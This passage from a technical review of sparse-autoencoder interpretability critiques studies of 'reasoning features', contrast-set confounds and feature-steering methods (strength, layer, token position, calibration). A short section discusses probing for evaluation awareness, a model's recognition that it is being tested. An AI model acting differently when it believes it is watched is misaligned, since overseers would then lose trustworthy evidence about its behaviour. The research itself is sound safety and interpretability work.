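where v₁ is the direction of the cue, which is always present at strength a. The random vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is spread evenly over k − 1 further directions, and its squared length averages 1. All k directions are at right angles to one another, and the dictionary W contains every one of them, so the SAE can't fail because it never learned a direction. The sparse code z is the one that minimises

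‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Since the directions are at right angles, each entry of z can be worked out separately. If h has the value x along some direction, the best entry minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the derivative is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. Negative values work the same way, so the solution is

z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

Every direction loses λ/2, and any direction with a value smaller than that drops out completely. The cue has its whole strength in one direction and loses λ/2 once. The rest has a typical value of only b/√(k − 1) in each direction, so with enough directions nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on the average energy (squared length) that the code recovers from the rest:

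recovered energy ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a = b = 1, so that the cue and the rest have equal energy on average, and λ = 0.2. The code keeps the cue at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the rest is spread over 100 dimensions, its typical value in each is 0.1, which equals the threshold. Then u = 1 and the bound is about 0.48. With 900 dimensions, the typical value falls to 0.033, u rises to 3 and the bound is about 0.003. The exact values, from a formula in the proof, are lower, at about 0.15 and 0.0004.

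Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the K largest activations. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for these SAEs, which almost always preserve the cue but recover only a fraction of the rest, at most on the order of K log k / k.

The argument depends on the rest being spread evenly over many dimensions. With five dimensions instead of 900, the same formula gives a recovered energy of about 0.69, so most of the rest survives. If a model's reasoning consists of a few recurring operations, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, an SAE could represent each of them well. Real SAEs also learn their dictionaries, and the learned directions overlap. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and say it isn't a complete account of SAE training. The analysis shows that the rest can be lost even when the dictionary has all the right directions, but whether this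 happens to reasoning has to be tested.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

To answer it, Ma and colleagues collected candidate features in the usual way, by comparing 1,000 64-token chunks of reasoning text with 1,000 chunks of general web text. The reasoning text came from either s1K, which has worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, which covers a broader range of questions. They calculated Cohen's d from each feature's maximum activation in each chunk and kept the 100 features with the highest d. The average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments.

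They then tested whether a few words were enough to activate each feature:

1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the feature is most active in the reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into web text, for example three tokens per chunk.
3. Measure how much the feature's activation rises compared with unaltered web text, again as Cohen's d.
4. Repeat this with eight ways of inserting the words, and keep the largest effect.

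Features with an effect of at least 0.8 counted as token-driven, those from 0.5 to 0.8 as partially token-driven, and those from 0.2 to 0.5 as weakly token-driven. The remaining features, with smaller or statistically insignificant effects, counted as context-dependent.

In the main experiments of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, between 45% and 90% of the features were at least weakly token-driven. These experiments cover 14 configurations of model, layer and dataset, using two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. The abstract gives the same range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight, with three other models and two other ranking scores, widen it to between 43% and 96%. An earlier version of the paper had 20 configurations and a range of 59% to 94%.

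These percentages include features on which the inserted words had only a small effect. The share on which they had a large effect ranges from 23% to 66% in the main experiments and from 1% to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models, so sensitivity to single words varies a lot between models.

For one Gemma 3 12B configuration, Ma and colleagues also report raw activations. Averaged over features, the mean was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text. They conclude that the inserted words bring activations up to the level of real reasoning. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the typical activation after insertion was still less than half that on reasoning text.

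The test shows that words alone can activate many of these features, but it doesn't show that the features respond only to words. A feature that tracks reasoning might also fire on "Wait, let me check" in a news story, because those words are good evidence that someone has started to reason. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't rule out features that respond to both the cue and some aspect of the reasoning.

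### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The context-dependent features needed a different test because no short list of tokens explained them. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, the passages that most activated a feature and used it to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that fitted the hypothesis and paraphrases of top-activating reasoning passages. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning data. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

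None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments, or of the 117 tested in the three additional models, met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

Feature 163 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is typical. It was active on reasoning passages with phrases like "Initially, I need to examine the steps". According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects a sentence pattern that combines a purpose ("To reach..."), words for order ("first", "then") and words for necessity ("need", "must"). It fired strongly on tourist directions to a ruined temple, but did not fire on the reasoning passages when Gemini rewrote them without the pattern. Another feature, 13118, fired on instructions for packing china, with the plates wrapped "separately" and the cups "individually".

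Some of the published counterexamples are less convincing than others. One text counted as non-reasoning describes someone planning a critique of a novel, who first needs to consider the narrative and then identify its themes. Many people would call this reasoning. Some paraphrases turn a person thinking aloud into an impersonal summary. For example, a passage in which someone works out that a sticker problem calls for subtraction becomes a statement that the problem requires basic arithmetic. If the feature responds to deliberation in progress, it should be less active on the summary.

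The search is also adversarial, with up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, and few features may be specific enough to pass. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other landmarks. Running the same search on features with undisputed meanings would show whether reasoning features fail more often than others.

The choice of contrast set probably contributed to the result too. Mathematics solutions and web pages differ in almost every way listed in the table above, so comparing them will find many features for style and topic. Ma and colleagues' evidence is therefore stronger against loosely matched contrasts than against SAEs. The evidence also comes from models reading text that someone else wrote, and a model might use other features when it reasons through a problem itself.

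### Does steering rescue the reasoning features?

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B. They added the decoder direction of each of the top three features at layer 22, at twice the feature's highest activation on the reasoning data. They tested on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

| Feature added | AIME | GPQA |
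|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Only feature 578 changed the scores minimally, though the abstract describes all of these changes as minimal. Feature 1053 took the GPQA score well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same size, so we can't tell whether these features interfere with reasoning or whether adding any vector this large would have damaged the model's performance. The experiment gives no sign that the features help with reasoning, but the evidence is limited because it tested only three features at one strength.

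Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached the opposite conclusion with the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B. They started from words. By comparing the model family's reasoning traces with ordinary worked solutions, they picked ten words that signal doubt, reflection or exploration, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". Their score for a feature i is

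ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ(near) · Hᵢ^0.7 − pᵢ(elsewhere)

Here p(near) is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three after, and p(elsewhere) is its share in the remaining text. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words, so a feature that is active only around "perhaps" scores low.

The 200 highest-scoring features went through a manual review, which left 46. Galichin and colleagues tried steering with each of these on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They took the best nine, plus one that shortened the model's reasoning, and tested them on three benchmarks, using the majority answer out of four attempts. The steering strength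 was again twice the maximum activation. Here are three of the features:

| Feature added | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA | Thousands of tokens per answer (in the same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4, 3.9, 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0, 3.6, 7.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1, 4.7, 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1, 3.4, 6.7 |

Feature 16778 made the model reason for longer on all three tests, by 20.5% on MATH-500. This is the clearest effect in the study, and the gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more correct answers, and a rise to 56.7% is one. All the features share one unsteered baseline, so if that run scored low by chance, every feature looks better than it is. Galichin and colleagues also chose nine of the ten features for their MATH-500 accuracy, so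 the MATH-500 results in the table are probably too high. They link better performance to longer reasoning, but feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME and made the answers slightly shorter.

Longer reasoning could also come from a feature that only promotes certain words. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Muennighoff and others, who replaced the token that ends a model's reasoning with "wait" and saw its accuracy on competition problems rise substantially. A decoder direction that makes "wait" or "alternatively" more likely could have the same effect by prompting the model to continue reasoning with the mechanisms it already has. This is plausible for the features Galichin and colleagues selected, because their score rewards activity around such words. One could test it by inserting the words into the unsteered model's reasoning as often as the steered model produces them and comparing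 the accuracy.

One result from Galichin and colleagues is hard to explain if the features only detect words. They trained an SAE on ordinary text in Llama 3.1 8B, which hasn't been trained to reason this way, then continued training it after switching to reasoning text, to the reasoning model, or to both. They counted a feature as present if some decoder direction in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features was in the original SAE. Switching only the text produced 4% of them, switching only the model produced 0%, and switching both produced 51% or 60%, depending on the order. If the features only detected words like "wait", the ordinary model should also have them when processing the same text.

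However, further training may have rotated a word detector's direction until its cosine similarity fell below 0.7. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rotated features. The 46 features also came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model with reasoning text, so many of that SAE's features may match best under the same conditions, whatever they mean. Comparison with the percentages for features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the rise to 60% is specific to reasoning.

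The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues analysed layer 19 of the same DeepSeek-R1 model with Galichin and colleagues' SAE. Inserted words activated 77% of the top features for s1K and 59% for General Inquiry, and none of the 40 features tested further counted as genuine reasoning features. But Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so their candidates may not include the features that Galichin and colleagues steered. They tested what makes features fire, and their results show that a high contrast score doesn't justify the label "reasoning". Galichin and colleagues showed that steering with some decoder directions changes how long a reasoning model works on a problem. Both findings could be true of the same feature, if it fires on "wait" and also makes the model more likely to write "wait".

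### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

The cue a feature responds to can be smaller than a word. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by a language model. Some features behaved as their labels predicted. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

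Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", which is also the start of "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it with a coefficient of −20 and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote "coffin", while the steered model used other words, such as "casket". On a prompt about coffee, the same steering would probably have removed the word "coffee", which would have seemed to confirm the label. The test revealed the problem only because the funeral prompt involved the token "coff" but not coffee.

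Ronge and colleagues found the same problem in a feature labelled as being about Morocco, which also fires on "morsel" and "morals". A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires on whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself. They looked for examples like these and don't estimate how common they are. The "coff" feature also comes from one of the last of the model's 32 layers, where features may have more to do with particular output tokens.

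### Building a better contrast

One remedy is to use minimal pairs, in which the two texts differ only in what the behaviour requires. "How do I make a pipe bomb?" and "How do I make a bath bomb?" have the same form and length and differ by one word. A contrast set needs many pairs with different edits, because otherwise the top feature may just detect "pipe". Suitable pairs aren't always available. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering refusals, used matched safe prompts for a contrast-based method on one dataset, but used generic prompts for benchmarks that had no matched ones.

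A crossed design is more general, because it varies the behaviour and the suspected confound independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The usual contrast compares benchmark questions with casual user prompts, so the purpose and the format change together. The crossed design adds tests in a casual format and ordinary user requests in a benchmark format. Suppose a feature has these average activations (the numbers are made up):

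| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 8 | 1 |
| Ordinary use | 7 | 0 |

The usual contrast compares the top left cell with the bottom right one and gives a difference of 8. With all four cells, we can split this into 1 from changing the purpose within each format and 7 from changing the format within each purpose, so the feature responds mainly to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that Devbunova found that probes trained on the usual contrast mostly track format, but that a paired design separating format from purpose still recovers a real signal for purpose.

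A crossed design removes only the confounds that it crosses. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, the casual tests come from MuTual, a set of dialogues, and the casual user prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Within the casual format, purpose still varies with the dataset, so a feature for one dataset's phrasing could be mistaken for a feature for purpose.

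Cue-matched negatives and paraphrases apply the same idea to words and style. A cue-matched negative contains the cue without the behaviour, such as a sentence about a coffin for a coffee feature, or a recipe containing "wait" for a reasoning feature. A paraphrase has the behaviour without the cue. An ordinary contrast lacks both kinds of example. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negative sentences by their similarity to the texts that activate a feature. They found that such close negatives are better at exposing wrong explanations, which tend to be too broad. A negative about an unrelated subject would rarely reveal that the coffee feature responds to "coff".

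If a language model writes the paraphrases, it should rewrite both groups. Otherwise only one group will have that model's style, which creates a new confound.

All of these designs require the researcher to think of the confound first. Repeating the search with texts from a different source can reveal unsuspected confounds, since features for one dataset's quirks should drop out of the ranking. Ma and colleagues compared their top 100 features for s1K with their top 100 for General Inquiry at six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer. Only 11 to 32 features were on both lists, so most of the "reasoning features" found with one dataset would not have been found with the other.

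## How is a decoder direction added to a running model, and how strongly?

Contrasting texts, even well-matched ones, only shows when a feature fires. To find out what the feature's decoder direction does, researchers have to change the residual stream while the model runs. The several methods for doing this can give very different results, depending on whether the feature was already active.

### Six interventions on the same two texts

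Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token, aᵢ the activation of feature i, dᵢ its decoder direction and uᵢ = dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ that direction scaled to length 1. The table shows six interventions on the bridge feature from the earlier two-dimensional example, using two texts. The feature's direction is (1, 0). One text is about San Francisco but doesn't mention a bridge, so the feature is inactive. The other is about a bridge, and the feature's activation is 2.

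| Intervention | New vector | San Francisco text, x = (1.2, 1.6) | Bridge text, x = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a length of c = 3 | x + c uᵢ | (4.2, 1.6) | (5, 0) |
| Add s = 2 times a maximum activation of m = 2 | x + s m dᵢ | (5.2, 1.6) | (6, 0) |
| Clamp the activation to k = 3 | x + (k − aᵢ) dᵢ | (4.2, 1.6) | (3, 0) |
| Rescale the activation by r = 2 | x + (r − 1) aᵢ dᵢ | (1.2, 1.6) | (4, 0) |
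| Set the activation to zero | x − aᵢ dᵢ | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 0) |
| Project the direction out | x − (x·uᵢ) uᵢ | (0, 1.6) | (0, 0) |

Adding the direction shifts the model's activations by the same amount in both texts. Clamping adds only enough to raise the feature's activation to k, and lowers the activation if it is already above k. Rescaling and zeroing do nothing when the feature is inactive.

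This last property matters when the prompts are unrelated to the feature. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, tried to steer GPT-2 towards medicine on everyday conversational prompts. Multiplying the activations of the 320 most medical features raised the output's similarity to medical texts only from 0.140 to 0.148, while adding to the activations raised it to 0.381. The medical features were probably inactive on most of these prompts, so multiplying left their activations at zero. Joshi and colleagues call the multiplying baseline "clamp", so readers can't always tell from a method's name which formula a paper used.

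Projection removes everything that points along the bridge direction, including what other concepts contribute, without using the encoder. The San Francisco text loses its whole first coordinate, even though the bridge concept is absent from it.

### Subtracting a direction and switching a feature off

Researchers often "suppress" a feature by adding its direction with a negative coefficient, which is different from setting its activation to zero. Zeroing the bridge feature in the bridge text produces (0, 0). Subtracting 3 times the bridge direction instead produces (−1, 0), and the encoder then gives tax law an activation of 0.8, because the tax law direction points partly away from bridges. The same subtraction activates tax law at 0.48 in the San Francisco text, which has no bridge in it. Real SAEs contain such opposed pairs, like features 14004 and 3517, which Mayne and colleagues found.

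Steering with a large negative coefficient can also subtract far more than switching the feature off. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed their top-ranked Qwen feature with c = −1000. Its mean activation was 11.87 higher in the philosophical answers than in the practical ones. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, switching the feature off would subtract roughly 12 from the residual stream at an average token in a philosophical answer, so the steering subtracted more than 80 times as much. A change in behaviour at c = −1000 shows what happens when the residual stream is pushed far in the opposite direction. To learn what the feature contributes to ordinary answers, a researcher has to set it to zero.

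### Keeping the reconstruction error out

Some implementations change an activation inside the SAE and pass the decoder's output on to the next layer. Write ãᵢ for the changed activation. The model then continues from

x + (ãᵢ − aᵢ) dᵢ − e

where e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE doesn't capture. The model loses e at every steered token, even if the researcher changes no activation at all. In the earlier example of a text about both bridges and tax law, e has a length of 0.56, and x itself is only 0.63 long.

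The remedy is to compute e before the change and add it back afterwards, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, following Templeton and colleagues. The two copies of e cancel and leave x + (ãᵢ − aᵢ) dᵢ. Plain addition needs only the SAE's stored decoder direction, so the SAE doesn't have to be run. Clamping also requires running the encoder, but only to measure how active the feature already is.

Arad et al. and Joshi et al. both pass on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error e. Joshi et al. also run their unsteered baseline through the SAE, so e is missing from both the steered and unsteered runs. When Arad et al. measure how strongly a feature promotes its tokens, they compare the steered model with the original one, so the difference includes the effect of losing e as well as the effect of the feature. They use a large steering factor of 10 for this measurement, so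 the feature probably accounts for much more of the difference than the loss of e does.

### Which layer

A feature belongs to the layer whose activations the SAE was trained on, so the choice of layer comes before the search for features. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, the tokens that activated a feature were often the ones its decoder direction pointed to, but amplifying the feature hardly made the model produce them. In the last third, amplifying a feature strongly promoted the tokens its decoder direction pointed to, but these no longer matched the tokens that activated it. In the layers between, both the match and the effect of amplification were weak.

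This favours late layers, and most studies steer in the second half of the model. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) steers at around four-fifths of the model's depth, at layer 20 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 in 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of the 9B model, then tested it on layer 17, which they had picked arbitrarily and not used for tuning.

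However, a direction that promotes words directly is a poor candidate for a broader concept, as the "coff" feature from one of Llama's last layers showed. A whole behaviour may also be harder to change at later layers. In *Look Before You Steer*, 12% of the refusal features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B failed to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points at any tested strength, compared with 27% at layer 22. In the 9B model, the share was 3% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. This may be because fewer layers remain to turn the added vector into a refusal, but the tests also used different features at each layer, which could have affected the results.

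### Which tokens

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the direction at every token of the prompt, the chat-format markers and the generated reply. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamp at all tokens, including the marker that begins every text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) steers only the tokens that the model generates.

Adding a direction to the prompt tests something different from adding it to the reply. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a vector added to the prompt changes how the model processes the request. If adding a "harm" direction to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, the direction may have caused the model to represent the request as harmful. If adding the direction only to the reply also causes refusal, the model has processed the original request unchanged, so the direction more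 likely promotes refusal itself. A study that steers all positions can't separate these explanations.

Steering fewer tokens usually does less damage. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering every token to make Llama 3.1 8B less toxic raised the perplexity of its answers (how improbable the text is under a language model) from 23.0 to 48.6, while steering a fifth of the tokens raised it only to 27.2. A measure of repeated three-token sequences rose from 0.01 to 0.12 with full steering and to 0.03 with partial steering. These figures measure only the damage, and steering a fifth of the tokens is also a weaker intervention. A language model acting as judge preferred the unsteered answers in both cases, by similar margins.

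Steering a single position can have a lasting effect because every later token can attend to it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses this in prefix steering, which applies a constant coefficient to only the first k positions, starting with the last prompt token.

Most methods add the direction at one token position or use the same coefficient at every position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead sets a separate coefficient for each token, to imitate how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations by different amounts at different tokens.

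### What a coefficient of 1000 means

The effect of adding c uᵢ depends on how long x is. The squared length of the new vector is

‖x + c uᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² + 2c (x·uᵢ) + c²

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the middle term is often small. If it is zero, the norm ratio, meaning the new length divided by the old one, is

‖x + c uᵢ‖ / ‖x‖ = √(1 + (c/‖x‖)²)

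and the cosine between the new vector and the old one is 1 divided by this ratio. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their ranges of c by the mean norm of the residual stream over all prompt tokens. The last column applies the formula to the largest c:

| Model | Steered layer | Mean norm | Range of c | Norm ratio by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1577 | ±1000 | 1.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 772 | ±400 | 1.13 |
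| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 35 | ±10 | 1.04 |

A coefficient of 10 is at the edge of the range for Llama and would be negligible for Qwen.

The measured norm ratio for Qwen at c = −1000 was 1.57, much higher than the 1.18 the formula gives for the prompt's mean norm of 1577. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the difference to the reply tokens, whose mean norm is only about 840. The formula does give a similar ratio, 1.55, for that norm. But they also state that they measured the ratio on the prompt, so the explanation doesn't fit.

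A few tokens with very large norms would explain the measured norm ratios better, and in many models the first token of a text has such a norm. In a made-up prompt where 19 of 20 tokens have a norm of 800 and one has a norm of 16,340, the mean norm is 1577, but the average norm ratio at a coefficient of 1000 is 1.57. The ratio is 1.17 at 500 and 2.07 at 1500, which match the values measured at −500 and −1500. If this explanation is right, steering changes a typical token much more, relative to its norm, than the mean norm suggests. The same probably holds for Llama, where random vectors of length 17.9 produced a norm ratio of 1.74, although the formula gives 1.12 for a norm of 35.

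One can avoid the problem by scaling the push to each token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

x + α‖x‖u

with α between 0 and 1, because norms vary so much between layers and models that a fixed coefficient could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. For a direction at right angles to x, the norm ratio is then √(1 + α²) at every token, and at most 1.41.

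Other papers take their unit from the SAE. Galichin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues add twice the feature's own maximum activation on reasoning text. Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the highest activation that any feature has on the current prompt. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps features for hazards to one or two times their mean activation on true-positive cases. The numbers look alike but mean different things:

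| Work | Strength | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | up to 1000 | Length in the residual stream |
| Jedryszek and Crook | 5 | Length in the residual stream of a much smaller model |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 100 to 575 | Activation to which they clamp the feature |
| Galichin and colleagues | 2 | The feature's maximum activation on reasoning text |
| *Interpretability without actionability* | 1 or 2 | The feature's mean activation on true-positive cases |
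| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | 0 to 1 | Norm of x at the current token |

The unit of the steering coefficient can be unclear even within one paper. *Look Before You Steer* gives a formula that adds α dᵢ, with α up to 20. According to the paper, the output collapsed at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B because the residual-stream norm there was about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22, which made the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong. Under the printed formula, a larger norm would weaken the effect of the same α, so the code presumably multiplied α by the reported norm. The reported norms are also puzzling, since 75 is about a tenth of the norm that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured at layer 20 of the same model.

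Some methods rotate x by a chosen angle, or move it until its cosine with the direction reaches a target, instead of using an additive coefficient. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) puts these methods on a common scale by converting each angle θ into a target of cos θ, but still has to sweep the coefficient for plain addition separately, from −10 to 10. *One Token Can Be Enough* points out that a target cosine of zero still changes the activation. It makes the activation perpendicular to the direction, much as a projection does.

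### Steering several features at once

Joint steering adds the unit directions of several features with one shared coefficient:

x + c (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The length of the push is |c| times the norm of the sum, which follows from the cosines between the directions:

‖u₁ + … + uₙ‖² = n + 2 × (sum of the cosines over all pairs)

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with three features whose pairwise cosines were −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110. The sum of the three unit directions has norm √(3 + 2 × 0.328) = 1.91, so applying c = −500 to the sum moves the residual stream as far as a single feature with a coefficient of −955. Their Gemma features are almost orthogonal, so the norm is 1.724, close to √3.

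With more features, small overlaps between directions add up. The sum of 100 unit vectors at right angles to each other has norm 10, but if their pairwise cosines average just 0.05, the norm is 24.4. If a paper reports only c, readers can't tell whether joint steering worked because the features complement each other or because the added vector was longer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also compare the three features at 500 with a single feature at 1000, which shrinks some of the differences between joint and single-feature steering.

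### Searching for a strength

Steering has to be strong enough to visibly change the text but weak enough to keep it coherent. Joshi and colleagues show how narrow this range can be, using one "dog" feature in a Gemma model and the prompt "Complete this: I wish". At half their standard strength, the model wrote a sentence about every person's value that ended in barking noises. At the standard strength, it wrote fragments about squeaky toys, and at double strength, it wrote a list of words such as "leash" and "crate".

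*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of strength as still largely heuristic. Its analysis suggests limiting the search to strengths below the point where the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or its output stops depending on the prompt. The theory covers dense vectors made from mean differences, and the paper leaves SAE directions to future work.

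The usual way to choose a strength is to test a range of them. For each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They chose the best strength using part of the responses and reported its score on the rest, because the best of 20 noisy scores is too high on average. Arad and colleagues chose the strength with the highest ratio of success to perplexity, measuring success by the number of the feature's top logit-lens tokens that appear in a text. They excluded strengths that produced more than three such tokens per text, since the model was then likely to be repeating itself.

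Testing a range of strengths for every feature takes a lot of compute, and some studies use one strength for all features. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, does this. Jørgensen and Hansen think it puts SAEs at a disadvantage because features need different strengths. Jedryszek and Crook steered hundreds of features with a strength of 5 and counted 6.3% of the outputs as successes for an ordinary SAE and 13.0% for one trained with a penalty on large weights. Because they used a single strength, a failure could mean either that the feature doesn't steer the model or that it needed a different strength.

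The right strength can also vary between prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) records, for dense vectors, the strength at which a concept first appeared in the output for each prompt. The researchers expected that, if the direction in which the concept shifts a prompt determined the response, prompts shifted in similar directions would need similar strengths. They found no such relation (correlation of −0.034). A strength chosen by a sweep is therefore a compromise across the prompts tested.

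### Calibration in ContrastiveSteer

Joshi and colleagues propose a formula to replace the sweep when moving to a new model. Their method, ContrastiveSteer, scores each feature by its mean difference Δᵢ between texts from a domain and general text:

sᵢ = max(Δᵢ, 0) / maxⱼ Δⱼ

The method adds α sᵢ to the activation of every feature, so it steers many features in proportion to their scores. The strength for a model m is

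α_m = α_ref × z̄_m / z̄_ref

where z̄ is the mean of the non-zero activations on general text. The reference model is GPT-2, with α_ref = 5. If active features averaged 2 in GPT-2 and 20 in another model, the formula would give that model a strength of 50. Joshi and colleagues report that this recovered at least 93% of the gain in similarity to the domain's texts that a grid search achieved.

The formula corrects only for the scale of the activations. The added vector has length α‖Σᵢ sᵢdᵢ‖, which also depends on how many features have high scores and how much their directions overlap. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee readable text. One published finance example is little more than a series of sums of money.

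Joshi and colleagues also define contamination, the average of the steered activations weighted by 1 − sᵢ, as a warning sign of failed steering. They interpret a high value as a sign that the features are unsuitable or the steering is too weak. But steering adds α sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is never negative, to each feature's term in the average, so stronger steering can't lower contamination for given starting activations. Contamination can fall only if the steered text itself activates fewer unrelated features.

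### Strength that fades over the reply

Xie found that constant steering often made the model repeat a word, as in "Since Since Since", and let the strength decay instead:

α_t = α (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, and ω and k set how fast the strength decays. The paper lists 600 and 400 as values of ω, but these must be starting strengths α. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength falls to about 1 after eight or nine tokens, as the paper describes. If ω were 600, the steering would practically end after one token.

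Even with ω = 1, the strengths for the first four tokens are 600, 75, 22 and 9, so nearly all of the steering happens at the start of the reply. This fits Xie's observation that the method works much like appending a guiding word to the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes gentler schedules, in which the strength falls linearly to zero or decays exponentially. It also describes an adaptive rule, which compares the next-token probabilities with and without a test push and steers weakly where the push changes them little.

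Xie also rescales the steered vector to the length of x, so the norm ratio is always 1 even though the vector's direction changes. If the added vector is as long as x and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its size. A norm ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show that an intervention is small unless the paper also reports the cosine between x and the steered vector.

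### Predicting the strength from decoder geometry

*Look Before You Steer* tests whether the SAE's decoder matrix alone can predict how strongly a feature needs steering. For each feature, the researchers found the smallest coefficient on a grid from 0.25 to 20 that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. They compared this coefficient with both the feature's highest cosine with any other decoder direction and its neighbour density, which is the mean cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours.

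Features in crowded regions needed less steering. The table gives rank correlations, which compare only the order of the features, for those that reached the threshold:

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Neighbour density | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | −0.288 | −0.299 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | −0.512 | −0.425 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 92% | −0.125 | −0.150 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | −0.546 | −0.490 |
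| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | −0.327 | −0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | −0.220 | −0.163 |

The correlations are weaker at the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model, and at layer 24 of the 2B model they could be due to chance. They are useful for ranking the features but not for setting a coefficient. A regression that predicted the coefficient's size from the geometry explained at most 7% of the variance on held-out features.

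On Qwen3-8B, the order among the 98 features that reached the threshold was unrelated to geometry. Over all 113 features, the correlation was about +0.28, because the features that never reached the threshold tended to lie in more crowded regions. The researchers count this as predicting whether a feature is steerable at all. However, the sign is the opposite of Gemma's, so applying the Gemma rule to Qwen would have favored the wrong features.

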